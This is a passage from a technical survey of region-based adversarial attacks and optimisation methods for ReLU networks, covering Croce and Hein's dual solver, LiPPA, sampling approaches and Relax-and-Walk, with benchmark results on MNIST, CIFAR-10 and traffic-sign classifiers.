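Suppose the attack has already found (0.4, 0.8) on the three-neuron network, so that ½u² = 0.4, and now checks the region (on, on, on). The two constraints that matter there are 0.5 + 2z₁ − 2z₂ ≤ 0 for the margin and 0.5 − z₁ ≤ 0 for neuron 2. With multipliers of 0.4 and 1.3, z(μ) is (0.5, 0.8), and

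q(μ) = ½(0.25 + 0.64) + 0.4·(−0.1) + 1.3·0 = 0.405

This is more than 0.4, so the attack can discard the region without finding the best input there, (0.5, 0.75), which has a value of 0.40625.

Otherwise the solver runs for at most about 500 steps, which gives only an approximate solution. The resulting z may slightly violate some of the sign constraints, so the attack checks whether the network misclassifies it. If it doesn't, the attack moves further along the line from x through z, as long as the perturbation stays shorter than the current best. An accepted input may therefore lie just outside the region that produced it, but the network does misclassify it.

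This solver works only for ℓ2, because the simple formula for z(μ) comes from the squared distance. Croce and colleagues note that the attack could use other norms with a fast solver for them, but both papers report experiments only for ℓ2.

### Multiplying by a matrix without storing it

The largest network in the 2019 experiments has 2,883,593 neurons and takes images with 3,072 input values. Its constraint matrix would have nearly nine billion entries and take up about 35 gigabytes in single precision. Computing the entries would take as much computation as 3,072 forward passes, and the attack would have to repeat this for every region.

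However, the solver uses A only through the products Az and Aᵀμ, and the network can compute both. Each neuron's row in A is, up to sign, the gradient of that neuron's pre-activation with respect to the input. To compute Az, Croce and colleagues run z through the network with the biases removed and every ReLU fixed in its current state. The resulting pre-activations are the entries of Az, up to sign. The product Aᵀμ is the gradient of a weighted sum of pre-activations, so a backward pass computes it, as in training. The attack therefore needs little more memory than the network, and it can run entirely on a graphics processor.

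Gradient steps work best if all the rows of A have similar norms. In practice, the norms are similar within a layer but tend to be larger in higher layers. Measuring every row would take too much computation, so the solver samples ten rows per layer and divides all the layer's rows by the sample's average norm. It also gives extra weight to the margin constraint so that the iterates reach the class boundary sooner.

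The attack computes gradients, but Croce and colleagues call it "gradient-free" because it doesn't follow the gradient of the network's loss from one input to the next. It therefore has no step size that the attacker must adapt to each network.

The new solver was more than 1,000 times faster than the one from 2018, and the largest network was about 280 times bigger. The attack was still slow. It took 150 hours on one graphics processor, or 18 minutes per image, for 500 CIFAR-10 images and a network with about 375,000 neurons. Carlini–Wagner with 100,000 iterations took 55 hours.

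### Average and worst-case results on three datasets

For the main comparison, Croce and colleagues used three convolutional networks per dataset, one trained normally, one trained adversarially against ℓ2 perturbations, and one trained adversarially against ℓ∞ perturbations. Two of the MNIST networks came from a public challenge, and they trained the rest themselves. They measured robust accuracy on the first 500 test images at five ℓ2 radii per network. At each radius, they calculated the gap between the accuracy under each attack and the lowest accuracy under any attack. The table gives the average and largest gaps in percentage points.

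| Dataset | Region attack | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 iterations | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51 / 5.0 | 10.11 / 50.4 | 16.81 / 61.2 | 31.35 / 90.0 |
| Traffic signs | 0 / 0 | 2.37 / 12.6 | 1.72 / 4.2 | 6.43 / 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.60 / 1.4 | 5.15 / 20.4 | 0.37 / 1.8 | 8.12 / 12.2 |

On traffic signs, no other attack lowered the networks' accuracy more than the region attack did. These networks seem to have been easy to attack, since about 15 regions were enough to almost reach the final result on the network with ordinary training. Some regions were surprisingly large. The paper shows pairs of traffic-sign images that look quite different but are in the same region.

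On CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner was slightly better on average, while the region attack had the smaller worst-case gap. The difference in the averages corresponds to about one of the 500 test images, so the two attacks were practically equal there.

The large average gaps on MNIST come almost entirely from the network with ℓ∞ training. Without that network, the average gap calculated from the paper's figures is 0.76 points for the region attack and 0.72 for PGD. PGD was clearly better on the MNIST network with ℓ2 training, where it reduced accuracy at radius 2.5 to 36.6%, compared with 41.6% for the region attack.

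### The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network

This network comes from the work that made PGD the basis of adversarial training. It was trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and it does so well. Gradient-based attacks wrongly suggested that it was also robust against ℓ2 perturbations. The table gives its robust accuracy under three of the attacks. The last column gives the ordinary network's robust accuracy under the region attack.

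| ℓ2 radius | Carlini–Wagner | PGD | Region attack | Ordinary network, region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 88.8% | 87.8% | 73.6% | 47.4% |
| 1.5 | 77.6% | 74.8% | 25.8% | 7.8% |
| 2.0 | 64.4% | 53.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 53.8% | 24.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 3.0 | 46.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, the region attack found adversarial inputs for nearly all of the images. The best of the other attacks failed on more than half of them, so an evaluator who relied on it would have overestimated the network's robustness.

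Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, had already tested the network with many kinds of attack, including some that use only the predicted label. They found that its adversarial perturbations in the ℓ2 norm were as small as those of undefended networks. According to Croce and colleagues, taking the best of 11 attacks for each image had reduced the network's accuracy at radius 1.5 to 35%. The region attack alone reduced it to 25.8%.

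In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) traced the failure of gradient-based attacks to the network's first layer. Three of its filters have a single large weight and act as thresholds, switching on only when a pixel's brightness exceeds 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black, so nearly all of these neurons are off at the original image and their gradient is zero. An ℓ2 attacker is allowed to change the image enough to raise a few pixels above 0.3, but the gradient contains no information about which ones to choose.

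An ℓ∞ attack within the training budget doesn't have this problem, because it rarely moves a pixel across a threshold. Tramèr and Boneh trained a similar network and found the same contrast between attacks. Its ℓ2 accuracy was 78.1% under PGD and 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label.

This probably explains why the region attack does so well here. It starts from an image of another class, in which many of the relevant pixels are already bright and their threshold neurons are on. It then follows the class boundary back towards the original image, and its random steps can switch neurons even where the gradient is zero.

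The region attack also overestimated the network's robustness. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked the same network with their newer method, FAB, and reduced its accuracy at radius 2.0 to 0.2%.

### Provably robust and larger networks

Croce and colleagues also attacked eight small convolutional networks trained so that a verifier can prove them robust on many images. A weak attack overstates the robust accuracy of such networks, which makes the verifier appear to miss more robust images than it does. Across the eight networks and five ℓ2 radii, the region attack gave the lowest upper bound on robust accuracy, or tied for it, in 39 of 40 cases. The largest gap was again on an MNIST network trained for the ℓ∞ norm, where PGD left an accuracy of 27.0% at radius 2.0 and the region attack left 4.8%. On the CIFAR-10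 networks, the region attack improved on the best other attack by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

The largest networks in the paper were two residual networks for CIFAR-10, each with nearly 2.9 million neurons. These networks originally divided each image by its own standard deviation, which isn't an affine operation, so Croce and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant. They used only 100 test images and limited PGD to 1,000 restarts because 10,000 would have taken too long. They left out the Carlini–Wagner attack because it gave no meaningful results with its default settings.

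At this size, the region attack and PGD were almost equal. Over ten combinations of network and radius, the region attack reached a lower accuracy in five and PGD in three. All but one of these differences were a single image. The exception was the ℓ∞-trained network at radius 1.25, where the region attack left an accuracy of 12% and PGD 15%. In the FAB paper, Croce and Hein left the region attack out of their tests on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, because it could hardly handle networks of that scale.

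## Alternating linear programs with gradient steps, by Seck, Loosli and Canu in 2021

Seck and colleagues' attack, LiPPA (Linear Program Powered Attack), uses the gradient to choose the next region, whereas random sampling ignores the direction in which the margin falls. LiPPA solves the region program for the current activation pattern, then takes gradient steps from the solution until the pattern changes.

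Seck, Loosli and Canu wanted to find adversarial inputs that PGD misses, without waiting for an exact solver. Tjeng and colleagues had measured how many it misses on convolutional MNIST networks trained for provable robustness. On one network, adversarial inputs existed for 4.38% of the images, and PGD found them for 4.11%. On another, trained and tested with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, they existed for 48.98%, and PGD found them for 39.22%. PGD was far more likely to miss an image if its nearest adversarial input was close to the edge of the budget.

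### The algorithm

1. Solve the minimum-norm program in the original image's region. This is the same program that Bastani and colleagues used on its own in 2016.
2. From the solution, take steps with the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign method with a small step size. Stop as soon as the point has a new activation pattern, or after 50 steps.
3. Solve the region program for the new pattern.
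4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the perturbation is within the budget ε, the time or the number of rounds runs out, or the gradient steps find no new region.

In the experiments, each gradient step changes a pixel by 0.5/256, or about 0.002. Fifty steps can therefore change it by almost 0.1.

The paper doesn't specify how the attack chooses its target class, or where the gradient steps start if a region program has no solution. A natural choice is to continue from the point that selected the region. On the three-neuron network, this lets the ℓ∞ minimum-norm attack continue from (0, 0), where the program has no solution. The margin there falls equally fast in both coordinates, so three gradient steps with a step size of 0.2 lead to (0.6, 0.6), where all three neurons are on. That point isn't adversarial, but its region contains adversarial inputs, and the next program finds (0.5, 0.75), the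 closest adversarial input in the whole box.

### What the gradient step gains and loses

A gradient step can also free the procedure when it gets stuck at a point where neurons' inputs are exactly zero. On the *Reluplex* network, which returns its input, the sequential procedure got stuck at x = 0 because both neurons had to switch at once. A numerical solver usually stops just to one side of zero, where the output has a slope of 1, so one gradient step of ordinary length crosses into the other region.

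If the solver lands exactly on the tie, the result depends on which slope the software assigns to a ReLU at zero. Most software uses 0, so at x = 0 both neurons are treated as off, the gradient is zero, and the attack doesn't move.

The same convention causes trouble in the ℓ2 version of the three-neuron example, where the program for (on, on, on) stops at (0.5, 0.75) with neuron 2 tied. If the software treats the tied neuron as on, the gradient step lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which switches neuron 2 off, and the next program finds the closer input (0.4, 0.8). If the software treats it as off, the step raises both coordinates and neuron 2 stays on. The following step brings x₁ back to 0.5, and the point moves back and forth without leaving the region.

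With the gradient step, LiPPA loses the guarantee that the objective never gets worse. That guarantee requires each new region to contain the previous solution, but a gradient step can skip a narrow region and land in one that doesn't. Suppose there is a single input, the original is at 0, and the program finds the class boundary at 1. If the next region boundary is at 1.001, a step of 0.002 lands beyond it, and the new region's closest point to the original is at 1.001, which is worse than 1. Later rounds may move even further away, because the gradient step lowers the margin without accounting for distance.

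The published algorithm keeps only the latest adversarial input it finds, though an attacker could keep the closest one instead. Keeping the latest is enough to decide whether an adversarial input exists within the budget, because the attack then stops at the first one it finds. It is a greater drawback when measuring the minimum distance. Activation patterns can recur, so the attack needs its limits on time and rounds.

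LiPPA also relies on the gradient, as PGD does, and can choose the next region poorly when the gradient is zero or misleading near the image. Random sampling avoids this problem. The threshold neurons in the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network caused it for ℓ2 attacks.

### Fixing the binary variables

LiPPA's linear program for each region is the exact mixed-integer program with its binary variables fixed. An attacker who has already set up the mixed-integer program can therefore reuse it, changing only those values each round, without computing an affine map for each region.

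A mixed-integer solver normally uses branch and bound. It fixes some of the yes/no variables, relaxes the others, and abandons a branch when the relaxed problem rules out a better solution there. LiPPA skips this and tries complete patterns directly. It doesn't compute a lower bound on the minimum distance, so a failed run doesn't prove that the image is robust.

Every pattern LiPPA tries comes from an actual input, whereas the solver may spend time on combinations that no input produces. On the three-neuron network, (off, on, on) is impossible, because neurons 2 and 3 are both on only if x₁ and x₂ are at least 0.5, and z₁ is then at least 1.5. The extra constraint

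q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1 + q₁

would rule this combination out in advance. Seck and colleagues suggest that such constraints could speed up exact verification by several orders of magnitude, but they leave the problem of finding them to future work.

### Counting regions around MNIST images

To see how many activation patterns an attack might encounter, Seck and colleagues sampled up to 6,144 random points within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 of each of the first 100 MNIST test images. They counted the distinct patterns and the neurons that changed state. All four networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Two were trained adversarially with PGD, and one was trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss (here called certified training). The table gives averages per image, with the training budget in brackets.

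| Training | Neurons that changed state | Possible combinations of their states | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.54 | 24.4 million | 541 |
| Adversarial (0.05) | 14.89 | 30,400 | 198 |
| Adversarial (0.1) | 7.94 | 246 | 49 |
| Certified (0.1) | 4.32 | 20 | 14 |

Seck and colleagues conclude that there are far fewer regions than combinations. Their evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because 6,144 points can fall in at most 6,144 regions. The 541 regions found for the ordinary network are therefore a lower bound, and the true number could be much larger.

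Random points also rarely reach the walls that an attacker can. Within an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can change every pixel in the direction that helps most, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. For a first-layer neuron with 784 normally distributed weights, the largest possible change in the pre-activation is about 39 times the standard deviation of the change from uniform random noise. Seck and colleagues adjusted their sampling to fill the box better, but they don't explain how.

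Bounds from the exact method instead overestimate the number of unstable neurons, since they count every neuron that the solver can't prove stable. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with two layers of 200 neurons, Tjeng and colleagues counted 55 such neurons per image at a budget of 0.1. This is seven times the sampled figure for the corresponding network in the table, but their network was twice as wide and their budget twice as large.

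The differences between training methods are more informative, because the sampling was the same for all four networks. Random points around an image fall into about eleven times as many regions on the ordinary network as on the one with adversarial training at 0.1. An attack that samples regions at random therefore has more regions to search on ordinary networks, but adversarial inputs are also more common there.

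### Results on the same images

Seck and colleagues tested LiPPA on ten public MNIST networks, using the first 1,000 test images. They measured robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy and includes images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Any attack gives a lower bound on robust error, so a higher figure means a stronger attack.

For seven of the networks, Croce and colleagues had published bounds on the same 1,000 images in their work on enlarging linear regions. Their lower bounds combine PGD with 40 iterations, the randomised region attack, and the exact solver with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The fully connected networks have one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, and the convolutional ones have two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 neurons. "Region penalty" is the training method that pushes region and class boundaries away from the data.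 All figures are percentages for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

| Training | Network | Earlier lower bound | LiPPA | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fully connected | 93.0 | 94.3 | 100 |
| Adversarial | Fully connected | 10.0 | 11.9 | 99.0 |
| Adversarial | Convolutional | 3.0 | 4.5 | 100 |
| Region penalty | Fully connected | 22.5 | 21.3 | 24.9 |
| Region penalty | Convolutional | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
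| Both | Fully connected | 14.0 | 13.4 | 14.1 |
| Both | Convolutional | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

LiPPA improved on the earlier bound by 13, 19 and 15 images for the first three networks, where the solver had left most images undecided. It found adversarial inputs for these networks that all the earlier methods had missed. It did worse on the four networks with the region penalty, where the solver had decided nearly every image.

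For two of those four networks, the earlier lower and upper bounds are equal, so the exact robust error is known. LiPPA found 58 of the 60 vulnerable images on the first network and 32 of the 36 on the second. Judging by the networks' ordinary error rates, about 17 and 12 of these vulnerable images were misclassified even without an attack. LiPPA therefore missed 2 of the roughly 43 images that required an attack on the first network, and 4 of the roughly 24 on the second.

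Beating a time-limited solver is less impressive on networks where the solver makes almost no progress. In a separate test on 1,000 images, Croce and colleagues ran the solver alone on an ordinary convolutional network. After almost 2,000 minutes, it had only bounded the robust error between 1% and 100%. On networks trained with the region penalty, the solver took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images.

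More time can also help the solver considerably. With a 120-second limit, the bounds on robust error for the network that LiPPA attacked were 3% and 100%. Tjeng and colleagues allowed 1,200 seconds per image on another adversarially trained network with the same convolutional architecture, and found that its robust error was between 4.21% and 7.21%.

The comparison also doesn't show whether gradients choose regions better than random sampling does. The published bounds give only the best result from any of the three earlier methods, and Seck and colleagues didn't run the randomised region attack separately.

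### Results on different images

The other three networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The earlier bounds for these networks come from *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which used all 10,000 test images and allowed the exact solver an hour per image. The LiPPA figures are again for the first 1,000 images.

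| Training | ℓ∞ budget | PGD | Solver, lower bound | LiPPA | Solver, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37 | 53.37 | 63.30 | 94.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 | 20.40 | 34.37 |
| Certified | 0.2 | 33.85 | 36.33 | 38.3 | 36.33 |

In the last row, LiPPA reached an error of 38.3% on the first 1,000 test images, while the exact robust error over the whole test set is 36.33%. No attack can exceed the exact value on the same images, so the first 1,000 must be harder to classify robustly than the test set as a whole, by at least 1.97 percentage points on this network.

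On the other two networks, LiPPA leads by about ten and four points. The robust error of a random sample of 1,000 images would typically differ from that of the whole test set by one to two points. LiPPA therefore probably found inputs that both PGD and the solver had missed, especially on the ordinary network, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Quick successes and slow failures

Successful searches took between 0.25 and 2.45 seconds on average, depending on the network. Failed ones took 16 to 17 seconds on the small fully connected networks and 30 to 37 seconds on the convolutional ones. Seck and colleagues recommend a time limit because a search that has run for more than a few seconds will probably fail. LiPPA was still slower than gradient-based attacks on a graphics processor.

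The exact solver slows down as more neurons could be either active or inactive. The convolutional network that took Tjeng and colleagues' solver 3.5 seconds per image had certified training and about 121 possibly unstable neurons out of 4,804. An adversarially trained network of the same size had about 546 and took 136 seconds. LiPPA is most useful on adversarially trained networks like this one, because an attacker can often get the exact answer in a reasonable time when the network has certified training.

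### What a test on MNIST can show

All of LiPPA's results are for ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST networks with at most about 5,000 hidden neurons. They show that linear programs guided by gradients can improve on published bounds for small networks, but not that the method scales to larger ones. Every round solves a linear program with constraints for all the hidden neurons, and a failed search already took half a minute on the convolutional networks.

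Croce and colleagues had also published bounds for networks with the same convolutional design on other datasets, where wide gaps between the lower and upper bounds left room for a better attack. For the adversarially trained networks, the robust error was between 29.5% and 81% on traffic signs at a budget of 4/255, and between 52.5% and 88.5% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Seck and colleagues didn't test LiPPA on either dataset.

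## Walking from region to region to optimise a trained network

Operations researchers use much the same procedure on surrogates, which are networks trained to imitate a process that takes a lot of time or computing power to simulate, such as a chemical reaction. They look for the input that maximises the surrogate's output.

A fixed-budget attack is one instance of this problem. Let w assign a weight to each of the network's outputs, and let X be the set of permitted inputs. The general task is to maximise wᵀf(x′) over X. For an attack, w is 1 for the competing class t, −1 for the correct class c and 0 for every other class, and X contains the valid images within ε of the original. Then

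max wᵀf(x′) = max (f_t(x′) − f_c(x′)) = −min m_t(x′), each over x′ ∈ X

*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) lists the attack as a special case in this way. The region walks below assume that X is a polytope, which is true for an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ budget. In surrogate problems, X is usually the whole input range rather than a small neighbourhood of one image, which lets many more neurons change state.

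### Why depth is hard for the exact solver

Even the best mixed-integer solvers can handle only fairly small networks with no more than a few hidden layers, according to *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer et al., 2026). One reason is that the number of binary variables grows with the number of neurons. Another is that the big-M constants, the bounds l and u on each pre-activation, typically grow exponentially with depth.

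The simplest way to compute these bounds is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network. It treats the neurons in a layer as independent, so it assumes that all can take their worst values at once. In a network with 100 neurons per layer and random weights at the usual scale (between −0.17 and 0.17), the upper bound grows about fourfold with each layer, although the typical output gets slightly smaller. Loose bounds make the triangle relaxation loose, so the solver can rule out few combinations without trying them.

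Training also affects how hard the mixed-integer program is to solve. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, added penalties during training that make the later program easier, and cut solution times by up to four orders of magnitude. Most of the comparisons below use untrained networks with random weights, so the exact solver may fall behind at different network sizes on trained classifiers.

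### One linear program per sampled region

Perakis and Tsiourvas (2022), in *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling*, start with a simple algorithm that draws an input uniformly at random from X, records the activation pattern, solves the region program and keeps the best solution found so far. Croce and Hein's attack also samples regions, but it draws its points near the best adversarial input so far rather than from all of X.

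An enhanced version also searches around the solutions of the region programs. At each such solution, it lets the binary variables of the tied neurons take either value, fixes all the others and solves a mixed-integer program. This gives the best input across all regions that contain the current point. The algorithm repeats the step from the new solution until nothing improves, then samples again. To save time, it searches only around solutions whose value differs from the best so far by less than two thirds of that best value.

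This deals with the ties that stopped the simpler rules. At (0.5, 0.5) on the three-neuron network, neurons 2 and 3 are tied, so the small program has two binary variables. It finds the global minimum at (0.5, 1). On the *Reluplex* network, it lets both neurons switch together at x = 0. The search checks every region at the stopping point, so that point is a local optimum, barring numerical error in deciding which neurons are tied. The first sample always triggers a search, so the algorithm has a local optimum from its first round.

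### How many samples are enough

Perakis and Tsiourvas prove two results for both versions. The first is that the best value found converges to the global maximum with probability one. Their proof relies on a theorem about random sequences that never decrease on average. This theorem shows that the best value converges, but not that its limit is the global maximum.

The missing step is short. Let p be the share of X's volume that lies in regions whose best input is a global maximiser. There are finitely many regions, and at least one region with positive volume contains a global maximiser, so p is greater than zero. The chance that N independent samples all miss these regions is

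(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ e^(−pN)

which tends to zero. It is at most δ if N ≥ ln(1/δ)/p. On the three-neuron network, the two regions that contain the global minimum fill a quarter of the box, so 19 samples are enough to find it with 99% probability. For an image classifier, p is unknown and may be extremely small.

The second result is a sample-complexity guarantee that does not use p. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the best value in a randomly sampled region, and let M be the largest possible value. Perakis and Tsiourvas assume that F satisfies von Mises' condition, meaning that it is twice differentiable with a positive slope near M and that

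(1 − F(s))·F″(s) / F′(s)² → −γ − 1 as s approaches M

for some number γ. Then, for small enough ε, the algorithm comes within ε of the maximum with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε^(−1/γ)

Here ε is the permitted error in the objective, not the attack budget. For a bounded objective, γ is negative. If the share of samples within ε of the maximum shrinks like εᵏ, then γ = −1/k. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of about 3,000 if k = 3 and about 30 billion if k = 10.

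The condition can't hold exactly for a ReLU network. The network has finitely many regions, so the best value in a random region takes finitely many values and F is a step function. Perakis and Tsiourvas support the assumption by fitting standard distributions to the values from 30 minutes of sampling. A beta distribution fitted best in 14 of 16 cases. Student's t fitted best in the other two, but it has no upper limit and so can't describe values that stop at a maximum. The proof also sets the constant in front of εᵏ to 1. The formula is therefore better used, after some sampling, as a rough estimate of how much more sampling might help.

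### Results against exact solvers

Perakis and Tsiourvas tested the algorithms on random networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 5 to 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1. They compared the algorithms with four mixed-integer formulations, including the big-M formulation with tightened bounds. Every method had one hour to run.

With one hidden layer, the enhanced algorithm always matched or slightly beat the best exact formulation. With two layers and at least 20 inputs, it beat the best exact formulation by 4% to 23%. The table gives the highest output found on some of the two-layer networks. The exact solver in the table uses the big-M formulation, and in the last column it starts from the result of 1,000 rounds of simple sampling.

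| Inputs | Simple sampling | Enhanced sampling | Exact solver | Exact solver, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.46 | 1.85 | 1.77 | 1.79 |
| 500 | 3.86 | 5.03 | 4.77 | 4.88 |
| 1,000 | 6.18 | 7.50 | 5.97 | 6.92 |

With 1,000 inputs, even simple sampling did better than an hour of exact solving. Some of the other formulations found no solution on certain networks until they were given a warm start. An attacker always has a warm start, because a forward pass on the original image gives a feasible solution. Perakis and Tsiourvas mention adversarial examples as a possible use but did not test the algorithms on them.

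### A walk that solves only linear programs

The enhanced algorithm's small programs don't stay small. With d inputs, a region program's solution can lie on d or more walls at once, and each wall that belongs to a neuron adds a binary variable. In 2024, Tong and colleagues therefore proposed Relax-and-Walk, which solves only linear programs. The walk works as follows:

1. Solve the region program at the current input x⁰ and call the solution x¹.
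2. If x¹ is better than the previous solution, move slightly past it in the same direction, to x¹ + 0.01(x¹ − x⁰). If this takes a coordinate outside the permitted range, leave that coordinate at its value in x¹.
3. Record the pattern at the new point and repeat. Stop when a program finds nothing better.

The small step replaces a rule for ties. It relies on the gradient usually changing little between neighbouring regions, so that a direction that was good in the last region is probably good in the next. A step that is too long can skip a small region, and rounding can hide the change in activation pattern if the step is too short.

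Starting from (0, 0) on the three-neuron network, the first program's solution is (0.5, 0.5), and the step leads to (0.505, 0.505), where all three neurons are on. The second program's solution is (0.5, 1). The third program, on the other side of neuron 2's boundary, has the same solution, and the walk stops. On the *Reluplex* network, the step moves from x = 0 to x = 0.01, and both neurons switch.

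The walk can still stop too early. All three neurons are off in 28% of the example's box, and the margin is constant there, so a walk that starts in this region never leaves it. The walk also doesn't check every region that touches its final point, so it can't guarantee a local optimum.

### Starting points from the relaxation

Relax-and-Walk solves the triangle relaxation of the whole network, a linear program, and starts its first walk at the solution. In the three-neuron example, this is (0.5, 1), which is already the global minimum. Relax-and-Walk doesn't choose its later starting points uniformly at random either.

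To find more starting points, the algorithm goes through the network layer by layer. It picks a neuron at random, favouring those whose relaxed variable is furthest from the neuron's actual state at the latest solution. It then forces that neuron into the opposite state and solves the relaxation again. If there is a solution, a new walk starts there. If not, the algorithm drops the constraint and tries another neuron. After trying every neuron, it removes all the constraints and restarts from the first solution.

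Tong and colleagues compared Relax-and-Walk with Perakis and Tsiourvas's enhanced algorithm and with the Gurobi solver on 90 random networks. The networks had 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs and one to three hidden layers of 100 or 500 neurons. Each method had one hour. Relax-and-Walk's result was at least 1% better than the enhanced algorithm's in 64.4% of cases and at least 1% worse in 12.2%. Against Gurobi, the figures were 55.1% and 12.4%.

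The next table shows the average number of local searches each algorithm completed in the hour, with Relax-and-Walk first and the enhanced sampling algorithm second.

| Hidden layers × width | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 2,882 / 2,562 | 1,038 / 548 | 135 / 100 |
| 1 × 500 | 175 / 165 | 80 / 4.4 | 16 / 1 |
| 2 × 100 | 429 / 230 | 331 / 40 | 56 / 12 |
| 2 × 500 | 10 / 2.8 | 25 / 1 | 6 / 1 |
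| 3 × 100 | 422 / 197 | 204 / 18 | 34 / 4.2 |
| 3 × 500 | 11.5 / 2 | 15 / 1 | 3 / 1 |

With 10 inputs and one hidden layer, the walk and the mixed-integer search are nearly equal, because few neurons can be tied at once. With 100 or more inputs and 500 neurons per layer, the mixed-integer search rarely gets beyond its first local optimum. The walk also slows down, and on the largest networks it finished only three times in an hour.

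Gurobi could handle networks with one hidden layer even at 1,000 inputs, but it often found no feasible solution on networks that were both deep and wide. A warm start would have prevented this. Relax-and-Walk could not start on four networks with 10 inputs because Gurobi could not solve the linear relaxation that provides the starting point.

### Fifty adversarial problems on MNIST

The same paper includes a fixed-budget attack, in which the attacker could change each of 50 MNIST images by up to 5 in the ℓ1 norm. The classifier had two hidden layers of 500 neurons and an accuracy of 97.04%, and the target was another likely class. After an hour per image, Relax-and-Walk's objective was at least 1% better than Gurobi's on 68% of the images and at least 1% worse on 30%. On five images, Relax-and-Walk found an adversarial input where Gurobi found none.

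This lead is smaller than the one on the larger random networks. Tong and colleagues don't report how many images Gurobi alone solved, and they ran no gradient-based attack on the same problems. An hour on ten processor cores is also a lot of computing time for one MNIST image.

### Replacing the linear programs with gradient steps

In December 2025, Tong and colleagues replaced the linear programs with gradient steps to further reduce the computation each step needs. They compared three gradient algorithms with the linear-program walk.

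The simplest method, projected gradient ascent, works like PGD, but each step is γ∇f(x) for a fixed γ. The second method adds restarts. The gradient is constant within a linear region, so it doesn't shrink as the search approaches a local maximum, and the algorithm can't use its size to decide when to stop. Instead, the algorithm counts improvements that are small relative to the current value. After 100 to 1,000 of them, depending on the setting, it restarts from a random perturbation of the best input so far.

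The third algorithm also adapts the step to the size of the regions. It runs the network at x and at x + ∇f(x), notes how much each pre-activation z changes, and computes

u = the smallest non-negative value of −z/Δz over all neurons

If the pre-activations changed at a constant rate, the first neuron would switch at x + u∇f(x). This point is exact for the first layer and an estimate for deeper ones. At (0, 0) in the three-neuron example, u is 0.5 and the wall is at (0.5, 0.5), the same point that the first linear program found. With the paper's settings, the step's length is the larger of γ‖∇f(x)‖ and u. The distance to the wall is u‖∇f(x)‖, so if the gradient's norm is 0.01, the step is at least 100 times as long as the distance to the nearest wall. This keeps the search moving in deep networks, where random weights make the gradient very small.

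### Where gradient search overtakes the walk

Tong and colleagues tested networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs, two to eight hidden layers, and 100, 1,000 or 10,000 neurons per layer. They generated 20 random networks for each of the 36 combinations and gave every algorithm two hours on one processor core. The largest networks had 80,000 neurons, compared with 1,500 in the 2024 paper.

The linear-program walk clearly led in only three of the 12 combinations of depth and width, those with the smallest networks. The region-adapted gradient algorithm was best at depths six and eight, but at depth two it did worse than the version that only adds restarts. These two gradient algorithms were about equal with 10 inputs, and the adapted one was clearly better with 100 or 1,000.

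The crossover happens mainly because each step of the walk takes much more computation than a gradient step. A gradient step uses each weight a few times, so its computation grows with depth times width squared, plus inputs times width. A linear program in the layered form has all the weights as coefficients, about 700 million of them in the largest networks, and the solver has to work through them many times. Solving one linear program makes more progress than taking one gradient step, and the walk did gain on the other algorithms as the time limit rose from 30 minutes to two hours, but on large networks it couldn't take enough steps.

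The study doesn't directly show where gradient search overtakes exact solvers, because Tong and colleagues didn't run Gurobi or the mixed-integer search. They rely on the 2024 results, in which the walk already scaled better than both. The study also provides little evidence about region programs with faster solvers, because it didn't test any like the dual solver that Croce and colleagues built in 2019, which needs only forward and backward passes through the network.

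Tuning gave the gradient algorithms an advantage. For each algorithm and network size, Tong and colleagues tried 45 settings on each of five extra networks for five minutes at a time, which adds up to almost 19 hours before the two-hour runs began. An attacker could spread this tuning time over many images, but the walk needed no such search.

The search over γ may also have favoured the region-adapted algorithm, because it went no higher than 5 and may have included no suitable value for the simpler algorithms on deep networks. In a separate test with 1,000 inputs and six layers of 1,000 neurons, the version without region information converged poorly over 1,000 steps at both γ = 5 and γ = 50. An ℓ∞ attack with PGD avoids this difficulty because it uses only the gradient's sign and the attacker sets the step size directly.

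### Convex programs that look beyond one region

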